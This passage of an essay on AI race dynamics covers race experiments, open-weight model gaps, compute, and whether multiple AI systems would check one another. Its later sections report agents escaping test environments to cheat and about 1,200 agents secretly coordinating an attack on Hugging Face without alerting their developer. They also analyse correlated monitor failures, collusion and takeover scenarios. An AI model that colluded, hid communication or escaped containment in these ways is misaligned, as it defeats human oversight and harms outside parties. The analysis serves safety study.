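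This critical number also determines whether extra resources are dangerous. Giving each company more computing power always brings AGI sooner. In a small field it can also reduce the risk of catastrophe, because companies can do more safety work, but it increases the risk when the field is above the critical size. A government that restricted computing power could therefore make a crowded race safer or a small one more dangerous. The researchers suggest that limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain may work better than restricting resources alone.

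They also find that adding a competitor can help if the others expect it to be careful rather than to rush. A government project that put safety ahead of speed could give the public a safer route to AGI and encourage private companies to be more careful. If one company credibly committed to going slowly, its competitors would slow down too.

Competition can also make companies wait. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, compare competing companies with companies that act together to maximize their joint profits. A competing company may deploy AI too early to be first, which is more likely when the companies' technologies are similar. But it may also delay to learn from a rival's experience. With many rivals, every company might hope that another will go first. This could make companies usefully cautious with today's products, but it offers little protection against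 a disaster so severe that nobody can learn from it.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with many rounds, where teams choose in each round whether to move quickly or carefully. Teams can therefore respond to what their rivals have just done, which removes one of the main limits of the 2013 model. Two experiments in 2026, one with people and one with language models, are based on this work.

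### What people did in a race

The models assume that players calculate their best move, and real people could behave very differently. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports how 338 people behaved in an online race. Participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology.

In every round, each player chose either a safe move, which advanced their company by one step, or an unsafe move, which advanced it by 1.5. Players also earned some of the game's currency each round. Each earned 1 unit if both played safe and 2 if both played unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending in each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

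A winner who had played unsafe could lose everything in a setback. If the winner had played unsafe in every round, the chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Playing unsafe half the time halved that chance. Losers faced no such risk and kept their small earnings.

In a race of average length, two players who always played safe could expect 59 units each. Two who always played unsafe could expect 61 units each if the maximum risk was 10%, but only 27 if it was 60% and 7 if it was 90%. Mutual safety was therefore far better in the two riskier versions, but a player whose rival always played safe could win the whole prize with one unsafe move. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that move carried only a 10% chance of a setback.

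People chose unsafe moves about 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before collecting the data that people would play more safely at 90%. The researchers had also expected people's general willingness to take risks, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict unsafe play, but it did not. They later added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, whose members chose unsafe moves 64% of the time.

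When the researchers looked for other patterns, they found in one analysis that the odds of an unsafe move more than doubled if the opponent had just made one. This could be partly because some pairs were reckless throughout. When the researchers allowed for differences between pairs, the effect was weaker and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The evidence about falling behind is less convincing than the paper's title suggests. When both players had moved safely in the previous round, those who were further behind were more likely to make an unsafe move, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis also accounted for players' first moves. After a player's own unsafe move, the relationship was reversed. Unsafe moves also put players ahead, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a player's position from the habits that led to it.

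The experiment used only two-player races, so it did not test how the number of rivals affects play. If people copy unsafe moves, extra rivals could make a race more dangerous by giving them more unsafe moves to copy. If each rival independently plays unsafe half the time, the chance that at least one did so in the last round is 50% with one rival and 94% with four. But people might respond to what most of their rivals do rather than to the least safe one, in which case a larger group would not necessarily be more reckless.

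A setback in the experiment also hurt only the player who had taken the risk. The results therefore show how people behave when they risk only a few pounds of their own winnings. An AI developer might also risk everyone else's safety, but it would have to answer to employees, courts and governments.

### What language models did in larger races

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (*Humans Are More Diverse*, August 2026) had language models play the same game and extended it to groups of three, four and five. In each of these larger races, all the players were copies of one model. The researchers ran 180 of them with two small OpenAI models and recorded 6,120 decisions.

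| Model | Unsafe moves with 3 players | With 4 players | With 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Neither model became steadily more or less reckless as the group grew. This is weak evidence about the number of rivals, because Pham and colleagues also gave larger groups longer instructions and different payoffs. The players shared a fixed benefit in each round according to their speed, and safe players also paid a cost. If everyone played safe, each player earned 0.33 in a group of three, earned nothing in a group of four and lost 0.2 in a group of five. The study also included only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size, and no matching two-player races.

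It is also unclear how well the models followed the game. Pham and colleagues tested how well a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood a race. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. When the researchers gave it the correct arithmetic for each choice, its share of unsafe moves rose from 52% to 61%, although the rules had not changed. The models in the larger races may have followed the game better or worse than Qwen did.

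Being behind had no consistent effect either. With ordinary instructions, GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last. When the researchers told it to act like someone who enjoys risk, it made unsafe moves more often when it was leading, though the leaders may have been the copies that had already made more unsafe moves. GPT-5.4-nano made unsafe moves about 85% of the time under ordinary instructions, whatever its position.

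The clearest differences were between models. In a three-player race, replacing GPT-5-nano with GPT-5.4-nano raised the share of unsafe moves from 16% to 84%. Changing the number of players never changed either model's share by more than 11 percentage points. The instructions mattered about as much as the model. Pham and colleagues told seven models to act with different attitudes to risk, and going from the most cautious attitude to the boldest raised each model's share of unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points.

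## How openness changes the number of rivals

The race models in the last section assume a fixed number of teams, but real developers can create rivals by publishing what they know. Bostrom argues that if every developer could use the same algorithms and code, they would differ mainly in how much computing power and data they had. More of them would then be near the frontier, with smaller gaps between them, which would leave the leader less time to pause.

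A formula in one of Bostrom's notes shows why sharing ideas helps small groups most. Suppose an AI requires five key ideas, and a lone researcher has a 9.5% chance of finding any one of them in the time available, while a team of ten has a 63% chance. The team is about 13,000 times as likely as the individual to find all five, but less than seven times as likely to find the last one if the other four are already public. Openness therefore gives small groups a real chance when the last obstacle is an idea, but favors rich companies and governments when it is computing power, because they can afford more chips.

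Openness could also reduce the number of developers. A company that spends billions on a model has to earn the money back, which is harder if a rival gives away something almost as good. Bostrom notes that some incentives would remain, since copying takes time and a company can give away software to help sell a related product. Alibaba, for example, releases models and also sells cloud computing, but a company that sells only its models has no other business to fund new ones.

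### What each kind of openness does

Openness about science and code adds the most rivals, because it gives developers what they would otherwise have to discover themselves. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) argued that papers and data are less risky to release than code. A developer who has read a paper may still fail to reproduce its results, while anyone with enough computing power can run released code. Krakovna suggested publishing the code that sets an AI's objective, so that the public could check it, and withholding the code that makes the AI good at pursuing that objective. Separating the two would be hard with a language model, whose aims and abilities are in the same trained parameters.

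Bostrom's list of kinds of openness does not treat model weights separately. Releasing weights adds many users and a smaller number of developers. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that users can remove a released model's safeguards and that its developer cannot recall it.

Bostrom writes that sharing safety methods seems "unambiguously good", as long as it does not reveal too much else. It adds no rivals and makes the existing ones safer. But the condition can be hard to meet. For example, training models on human feedback began partly as safety research, and it also made them much more useful to customers.

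When a developer is open about its capabilities, including what it expects its systems to do next, everyone else can prepare. This openness might also reduce the number of rivals, because a government that knows how far its companies have got can judge when to take them over. Openness about code has the opposite effect, since it leaves less for a government to seize. But rivals who learn from openness about capabilities that the race is close may cut corners, as in the 2013 model.

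Finally, a developer can be open about its goals and about who controls it. This adds no rivals and can build trust. A competitor that expects to do tolerably well if the other side wins has less reason to hurry. In the race models, this openness lowers enmity. But a competitor would need a way to check the stated goals, and Bostrom suggests that a trusted neutral party could monitor progress at each organization.

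### Openness that a developer can withdraw

Publishing a method does less harm if dangerous AI is still far off, because the method would probably have spread by then even without publication. A developer could therefore publish early and become secretive near the end. But Bostrom points out that this gives up one of the main reasons for openness, the hope that it will stop anyone from monopolizing AI. If a developer can stop sharing whenever it likes, its present openness is not a credible promise to share advanced AI later.

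OpenAI had openness "built into its brand identity" when Bostrom wrote. In August 2025 it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, and two days later it began selling access to GPT-5, whose weights it kept private. On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, the free model scored 141 and the paid one 150. The highest score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the model OpenAI gave away was about eight months behind the one it sold.

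Chinese developers have also kept some models closed. Alibaba released the weights of many of its Qwen models but offered Qwen3-Max only as a service. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and released its weights in November. These releases don't guarantee that a rival will get the next model's weights, or get them in time to matter.

### Running a model and building the next one

Someone who downloads a model can use it, change it and build products on it, but has not joined the race. To build a better one, a developer needs training data, skilled researchers and enough chips for many experiments. Even running the largest models takes far more memory than a home computer has. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 1.4 terabytes at four bits each. However, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the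 performance frontier models had reached a year or less earlier.

The additional users matter for Bostrom's worry about attack and defense, even if none of them trains a model. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before Firefox users received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. If the leading developers paused, people who already have such a model would still have it.

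Released weights also help people who do build models. A developer can start its own training from them, study the model's design, or use the model to write training data. The most important use may be research, because if a model can do most of an AI researcher's work, anyone with the weights and enough chips can run thousands of copies to develop its successor. As released models improve, being able to run one will therefore come closer to being able to build the next, and computing power will become a more important barrier, as Bostrom's argument implies.

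A developer already needs less computing power to follow the leader than to lead. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about a tenth of the computing power that OpenAI had used for GPT-5 less than six months earlier. Kimi K2.5 scored only two points lower. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and neither figure includes failed experiments, which probably took more computing power at OpenAI because it had nobody to copy.

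### Catching up without released weights

A closed developer's capabilities can also spread to rivals, because anyone who can buy access to its model can train another model on the outputs. This is why Anthropic complains about fraudulent accounts. In April 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on the subject called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge".

Copying outputs brings a follower near the leader but not past it. Suppose the leader puts its model on sale two months after finishing it, and a follower needs three more months to train a copy. The follower will then be five months behind. If the leader waited another four months to sell the model, the follower would be nine months behind, but the leader would lose four months of sales and might lose customers to a close rival in the meantime.

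Published methods spread more slowly because readers have to get them working, and the descriptions may be incomplete. People who change jobs can fill in what is missing. Bostrom wrote that ideas spread in important part through the movement of staff and interns, and a new employee may also know which unpublished experiments failed or succeeded. These moves are probably the main reason the American companies stay close together in the race, since they hire from the same pool of people.

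Stealing a model's parameters is the fastest way to become a rival, but the thief, like anyone who downloads an openly released model, still needs researchers and chips to improve it. A company can rent the chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* describes a Tennessee data center owned by SpaceXAI and also used by Anthropic and two smaller AI companies, Cursor and Reflection.

### How many months separate developers

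In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones since January. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. This test was generous, because the open-weight model had to win in only 5% of simulations that allowed for uncertainty in the scores. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's estimated score to be higher, the gap grew to six months. The average difference in scores was 8 points, or about seven months at the frontier's usual rate of progress.

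The true gap may be larger still, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* describes tests of the open-weight Chinese model in April by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards institute, NIST. V4 looked about two months behind the American frontier on the benchmarks that DeepSeek had chosen to report, but about eight months behind on CAISI's own set, which CAISI had fixed in advance and which included non-public tests. V4 scored 97% on one mathematics competition, where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%, but only 44% on a private programming test, where GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

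CAISI's method treats models like students and tasks like exam questions, giving each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. It assumes the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)), finds the values that best fit the results, and puts the abilities on a scale where each extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 had an even chance of solving.

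The leading American companies are much closer to one another. These are some of Epoch AI's scores for models released in early 2026:

| Model | Developer | Release date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | February 19 | 156.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | March 5 | 156.1 |
| Muse Spark | Meta | April 8 | 155.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | April 16 | 156.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | Moonshot AI | April 20 | 151.6 |
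| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | April 23 | 158.2 |

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reached almost the same score within eight weeks of each other. GPT-5.5 then put OpenAI about two points ahead, a lead equal to less than two months of progress and well within the uncertainty of the scores. At least seven developers, three of them Chinese, had a model within nine points of GPT-5.5, or about eight months of progress. A leader that wanted to stop for six months would have had to consider nearly all of them.

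Newer estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones vary by subject. For hacking skills, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the gap at six to seven months in October. AISI had estimated four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In December, AISI found that the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well at breaking into three simulated networks as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which was released in June, about five months before Kimi's weights. Neither model completed AISI's hardest simulation, which OpenAI's newest models had solved in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

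Lambert (2026) warns in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that a single number doesn't show which abilities a model has. In June, yaroslavvb found in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index, the level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time scored 60. The 3.4-month gap only measures how much earlier a closed model had reached GLM-5.2's score. A follower with fewer chips and nobody to copy could take much longer than that to reach the leader's present level.

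### The gap in computing power

Chinese developers are much further behind in computing power than in models. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, examined one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia. They counted cooling units in satellite images to work out how much electricity the computers could use, and combined this with Huawei's chip sales. They estimated that the site was running about 113,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 had about 14 times as much computing power.

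By late November Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, about 18 times the total at China's Horinger site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that Horinger will reach only 141,000 in early 2028. The gap extends beyond this site. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. But Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips, and Rhodium Group estimated the overall gap between the United States and China at only about six to one.

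A 6- or 14-fold gap in computing power has coincided with a gap of four to eight months between models. This fits Bostrom's view that ideas spread easily and chips do not, but it also suggests that extra chips give a smaller lead than one might expect. For example, within the United States, Elon Musk's company xAI trained Grok 4 with more than seven times the computing power of GPT-5, by Epoch AI's rough estimates, but Grok 4 scored lower.

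Computing power may matter more in the next stage, when developers use it to run AI systems that do research. The gap in models could then widen even if every algorithm were public, and it would depend more on export policy. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

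### DeepSeek as a test

DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. According to Epoch AI, R1 rivaled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. If openness makes the race closer, more developers should have come near the frontier after the release, the gaps between developers should have shrunk, and the leaders should have sped up.

Open releases seem to have increased the number of strong developers behind the leaders without bringing them much closer to the leaders. When NIST tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, it found a growing number of Chinese companies at the frontier, both within China and among open-weight models. But the gap between open-weight and closed models did not shrink overall. Epoch AI estimated that it averaged three months from January 2023 to October 2025 and was four months in early 2026, although AISI's figures for hacking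 showed the gap shrinking.

R1 also had no clear effect on the leaders' speed. The top score on Epoch AI's index rose by 6 points a year with ordinary models, and by 14 a year after OpenAI introduced the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. OpenAI introduced them in September 2024, four months before R1, and did not release their weights. The rate stayed at 14 points a year after R1 came out. R1 may still have kept the leaders from slowing down or made them less careful, but the index doesn't measure either effect.

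Open weights have even less to do with how close the leading American companies are to each other. In spring 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were weeks apart, while the best downloadable models were months behind all three, so none of the three companies could have kept up with the others by using those models. Published research and staff moving between companies may have helped, but it is impossible to tell from the scores how much was due to these and how much to the companies' own work.

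Governments reacted more visibly. After R1's release, President Trump used his 2025 AI Action Plan to direct CAISI to test Chinese frontier models, and its first evaluation of DeepSeek followed, according to NIST. Amodei responded to R1 with an essay defending export controls, but those controls date from 2022, so DeepSeek can at most have strengthened the case for keeping and extending them.

The reaction to later releases depended on how strong the models seemed. Thorbecke reported in *DeepSeek's V4 Model Shows Widening Gap with US Frontier AI* that markets reacted little to V4 in April 2026, although it was also open-weight. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 a day earlier, so that release was not a response to V4. In July, Shen (2026) reported in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that analysts thought Kimi K3 could narrow the American lead to weeks. Days later, NIST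 published its *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), in which Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

Much of the alarm about R1 would probably have followed a closed release too, because American companies were frightened that a Chinese rival could build such a model so cheaply. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. Their claim about R1 is too sweeping, but it suggests that the free weights themselves took little business from the leaders in 2025.

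Openness may have given new Chinese rivals some of their methods, but their chips and money came from other sources. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips that now run popular models and have begun to train them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, the food-delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips.

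New rivals may not all be racing toward the same goal. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher told the House committee that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use rather than achieve AGI. Individual Chinese companies may be more ambitious than their government.

### Outside checks and the stakes of losing

Defenders of openness reply that it makes AI safer by letting outsiders look for faults. Bostrom notes that outsiders who can study a system can also make it more powerful, so at first glance the effects cancel out. He gives two reasons why safety might gain more. Developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about ability, because they get clearer feedback about ability. Outsiders may also care more about the public good than developers do, since they do not profit from the product. The second reason would reverse for an exceptionally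 public-spirited developer, but Bostrom adds that most groups will think they are exceptional whether or not they are.

DeepSeek V4 illustrates the benefit of openness. NIST ran the model on rented chips, without DeepSeek's help, and showed that it was less capable than the company's figures had indicated. This may have reduced the pressure to race, because a rival eight months behind is less alarming than one two months behind.

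Such checks do not always require public weights. AISI tested OpenAI's closed GPT-6 models with their cyber safeguards disabled, which ordinary customers cannot do. A developer can give the same access to several trusted testers without adding a rival. But the developer chooses the testers and can end their access, whereas anyone can examine released weights for as long as they like. Independent researchers would lose the most if developers stopped releasing weights.

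Bostrom also hopes openness could leave the race's losers better off, but today's open-weight releases only partly do this. They give a losing company a useful model, but not the winner's profits or any say in what the winner does next.

Owning shares in a rival would be a firmer promise, and Bostrom lists it among the ways to align developers' interests. In the earlier example of two evenly matched companies, where first place was worth 100 and second place nothing, being careful was worth 47.5 to a company and cutting corners 68. If each company owned 30% of the other, the winner would keep 70 and the loser would receive 30. Being careful would still be worth 47.5, but cutting corners would be worth only 52.7, and it would lose its advantage once each company owned just over 40% of the other. Competition authorities might well object to such large holdings, and the arrangement would not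 work with a rival in a country that did not allow them.

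## Whether many AI systems would keep one another in check

If no AI system is far ahead of the rest, one that escapes human control will face others that are about as capable. Most of these will presumably still be under human command, so people could use them to find the escaped system, block its attacks and shut it down. This is essentially what Altman hoped for in 2015. If it works, a field with many developers could be fairly safe even though some of them are careless.

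Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give a version of this argument in which people don't have to command the defenders. They imagine that each new superintelligence has a 10% chance of having values that suit humanity. If one system defeats all the others, people have a 10% chance of a good outcome. If a large population of systems survives, about a tenth will be on humanity's side, and people might gain influence through them, as small states do by joining coalitions. So Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein lean toward having several systems, though they worry about long wars between them in which people would die as bystanders.

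Their example depends on the systems' values being independent. If each system has a 10% chance of being friendly, the chance that at least one of ten independent systems is friendly is 65%. If all ten come from the same training method and turn out alike, that chance is still only 10%, and in the other 90% of cases people face ten hostile systems instead of one.

The argument therefore holds only if the defenders are about as capable as the system that escapes, do not share the fault that made it dangerous, and stay loyal to people. Defense must also be able to keep up with attack.

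### How much time a defender has

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also model a contest between two systems, in which the first attacks the second as soon as it can. The second starts later and survives only if its lag plus the time it needs to prepare a defense is shorter than the time the first needs to prepare an attack. For example, a system that is four weeks behind and needs two weeks to prepare will have its defense ready after six weeks. It survives if the attack takes eight weeks to prepare, but not if it takes five.

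A defender is certain to lose if it lags behind the attacker by more time than the attack takes. In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's illustrations, someone who expects the lag to last months, and attack and defense to take days each, should think it at least 92% likely that a single system will win. By this reasoning, open-weight models four to eight months behind would offer little protection against an attack that takes weeks, though the leading American companies' models might be close enough to help.

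A defender also loses if defense takes longer than attack, even with no lag. The attacks that GLM 5.3 built from Firefox's security fixes showed that this is already a problem in computer security. Defenders do better when they get a head start, as Firefox's makers did with Claude Mythos Preview. Basu (2026) reports in *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* that more than 100 companies, including Anthropic and Google, signed a letter in August warning of a "limited window" to prepare for much more widespread and sophisticated cyberattacks.

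The model is harsher than reality in some ways. It has only two systems, which cannot bargain, and it assumes that nobody prepares a defense until the second system exists. People could do much of this work in advance, as Buterin proposes.

### When the checkers share a flaw

Suppose three AI systems watch a fourth, and each misses 10% of its dangerous acts. If their failures are independent, all three miss the same act only 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they all fail for the same reason, they miss it together 10% of the time, and the second and third systems add nothing.

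Most real cases probably lie between these extremes. In the table below, each checker still fails 10% of the time, but some of those failures come from a shared flaw that makes all the checkers fail at once, and the rest are independent.

| Chance that a shared flaw blinds every checker | Chance that all of three fail | Chance that all of ten fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
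| 5% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

Even a 1% chance of a flaw shared by all three checkers makes it about eleven times as likely that they all fail. Adding seven more checkers that could share the flaw hardly helps, because the risk that they all fail would still be at least 1%.

Today's language models make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered thousands of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. This weakens the case for a balance of power among AI systems, because the systems doing the checking would have to be among the most capable.

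Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 pairs. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such case would be expected. Kohli estimates the number of independent votes in a panel as k/(1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.39, nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and an unlimited number to only 2.6. Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of 100 people, so some of these errors may be differences of interpretation.

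The correlation between pairs of models can also understate how often a whole group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All of them failed on 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the 2.3% that the correlations between pairs predicted. That is only 17 problems, so the figure is uncertain. Every model can also fail on a problem simply because it is hard, but every checker might miss a very subtle attack for the same reason.

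Choosing checkers from different companies may help less than one would expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two checkers fail together:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. If both checkers fail 10% of the time and the correlation is 0.36, they fail together 4.2% of the time. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but halving one checker's error rate lowers it to 2.9%, so improving one checker can help more than making the two less alike.

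The correlations in this example come from Gorbett and colleagues, who tested 15 open-weight models and used the models' internal activity to infer whether each one accepted a claim. Errors had a correlation of 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 across families. But pairing models from different families instead of the same family only reduced the share of false claims that both accepted from 9.8% to 8.9%. When the researchers read the models' activity another way, mixing families made the result slightly worse.

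All these studies measure mistakes on test questions, and two models that misread the same sentence do not necessarily share a dangerous aim. There is also some evidence of shared misbehavior, though it is less precise. The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens of incidents of misbehaving agents across all the major AI companies, and that Anthropic's agents also escaped from test environments to cheat on tasks. So different companies' systems are already developing similar faults, perhaps because the companies train them in similar ways.

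### Agents that act as one group

AI systems with different flaws might still fail to protect people. Bostrom points out that competition among modern humans did little to protect other hominid species. The analogy is limited because those species did not design modern humans and could not switch them off. People can do both with AI systems for now, but could lose these abilities if the systems cooperated against human control.

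In July 2026 a large group of AI agents cooperated in this way. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a difficult cybersecurity test and meant them to work separately. According to Basu, about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and organized themselves into a hierarchy. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack that lasted several days. Some agents risked their own success to help the group, and Amodei compared them to a "fanatically devoted collective".

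Any of the 1,200 agents could have checked the others by alerting OpenAI, but investigators found that only a handful considered it and none did. If each agent had independently had even a 1% chance of raising the alarm, the chance of all of them staying silent would have been less than one in 100,000. So either the agents were extremely unlikely to report one another, or their choices were far from independent.

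The agents sometimes restrained one another. When one proposed contacting a real person, another vetoed the idea and the first obeyed. But they asked one another what was allowed instead of asking OpenAI, so the group was setting its own rules.

The incident shows that a thousand agents can come to act almost as one within days. But these agents all belonged to one company and faced the same test, which gave them a common aim, so the incident does not show that agents from rival companies would join forces. A rival's agent might have had a reason to expose them.

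The investigation also showed how hard it can be to find an independent checker. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had six days to examine more than 70,000 messages and files and 1,300 transcripts. They relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the attack, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers, said they did not believe this agent had deceived them, but they could not confirm it. The AI investigators also missed evidence and made confident mistakes. A rival company's AI might have made the same mistakes, but it would not have been investigating its own actions.

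Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar aims could take over much of the internet. Cotra calls relying only on securing test environments a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months. She wants developers to find ways to train models with no motive to cheat, and she wants rules that apply to all developers.

### Crashes and the balance of power

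AI systems can also do harm together even when none of them is disloyal. Bostrom's example is the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Automated trading programs had reacted to one another's sales faster than people could follow. An automatic five-second halt in an important futures market helped end the fall. A stock exchange can order such a halt because it controls its own market, but nobody can stop all the AI systems of different companies and countries. Bostrom thinks more advanced systems may fail together in new ways, because they can plan and may be able to coordinate by means people lack.

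Bostrom doubts that a balance of power would last even if one formed. One system or coalition might make a breakthrough that let it defeat the others. Scholars of international relations have long debated a similar question about states. In 1964 Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer argued that a world of many powers is more stable than a world of two. With two powers, each can give all its attention to the other, but with ten equal powers, each can give any one rival only about 11% of its attention. They also thought that states with many partners would be less likely to treat any one partner purely as an enemy.

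Kenneth Waltz argued in the same year that two powers are more stable than several, because each knows whom to watch and neither depends much on allies. A state with many rivals can more easily misjudge who will oppose it. Two powers form one pair that could go to war, while ten powers form 45.

This debate is only a rough guide to AI. A government has limited attention, but an AI developer with enough chips can run more copies of its system to watch more rivals. States usually take years to gain or lose military strength, while the lead in AI can change within weeks. Neither Waltz nor Deutsch and Singer focused on what happens to the weak, who can be in danger even when the world is stable for its great powers.

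Bostrom compares people in a world of powerful AI systems to the small principalities of 17th-century Europe, which sought safety by joining whichever coalition seemed likely to win. He also describes a more attractive possibility, in which AI systems compete for customers and investors by offering good deals, as companies do. But companies operate under laws that a state enforces, and AI systems would likewise need a state powerful enough to regulate them. People would then depend on that state for protection at least as much as on the balance of power among the systems.

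### Several systems from one developer

If having many AI systems makes them easier to control, Bostrom's suggestion that a single developer could build them all and keep them balanced becomes attractive. But one developer's systems may be more alike and therefore more likely to fail together.

Kim and colleagues' results suggest that this disadvantage may be fairly small. After allowing for accuracy and other features, they found that two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer only about two percentage points more often than models from different companies on one set of questions, and seven points more often on another. A developer might be able to offset this by training its checkers on different data or rewarding them for finding faults.

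Rival developers have a better reason than a single developer to give their systems different goals. Bostrom notes that a developer is worse off if it builds an AI whose goal differs from its own, because that AI will not work purely for the developer's benefit. Competing companies would create this variety without trying to. The July incident also shows that a single developer may fail to keep its agents apart. Checkers that all obey one company cannot stop that company from abusing its power.

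### Losing influence without a rebellion

People could also lose control gradually while every AI system obeyed its owner. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) tells several stories in which AI leads to human extinction but no single person or system is the cause. In one, automated companies trade with one another until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Competition drives the process whichever companies take part, because if one slows down to keep people in charge, another takes its business.

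In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this could be dangerous, since economies and governments have served people fairly well partly because they needed them. Pay for labor makes up about 60% of US economic output, and workers are also the customers whose choices guide what companies make. Governments need taxpayers, and even dictators need soldiers and police. States that live on oil revenue already have less reason to listen to their citizens, and a state that lived on taxes from AI companies might have even less.

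Companies and governments that keep people involved in their decisions could fall behind those that don't. If fully automated companies and companies run by people each started with half of a market, and the automated ones grew by 20% a year and the others by 10%, the automated ones would have 85% of the market after 20 years. AI systems that watched one another for signs of rebellion would not catch this shift, because none of them would have rebelled.

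Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on governments to restrain the economy, or on voters to restrain governments, can move the problem instead of solving it. If a government taxed AI companies and supported everyone else, people would depend on a state that no longer needed their work or their taxes. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

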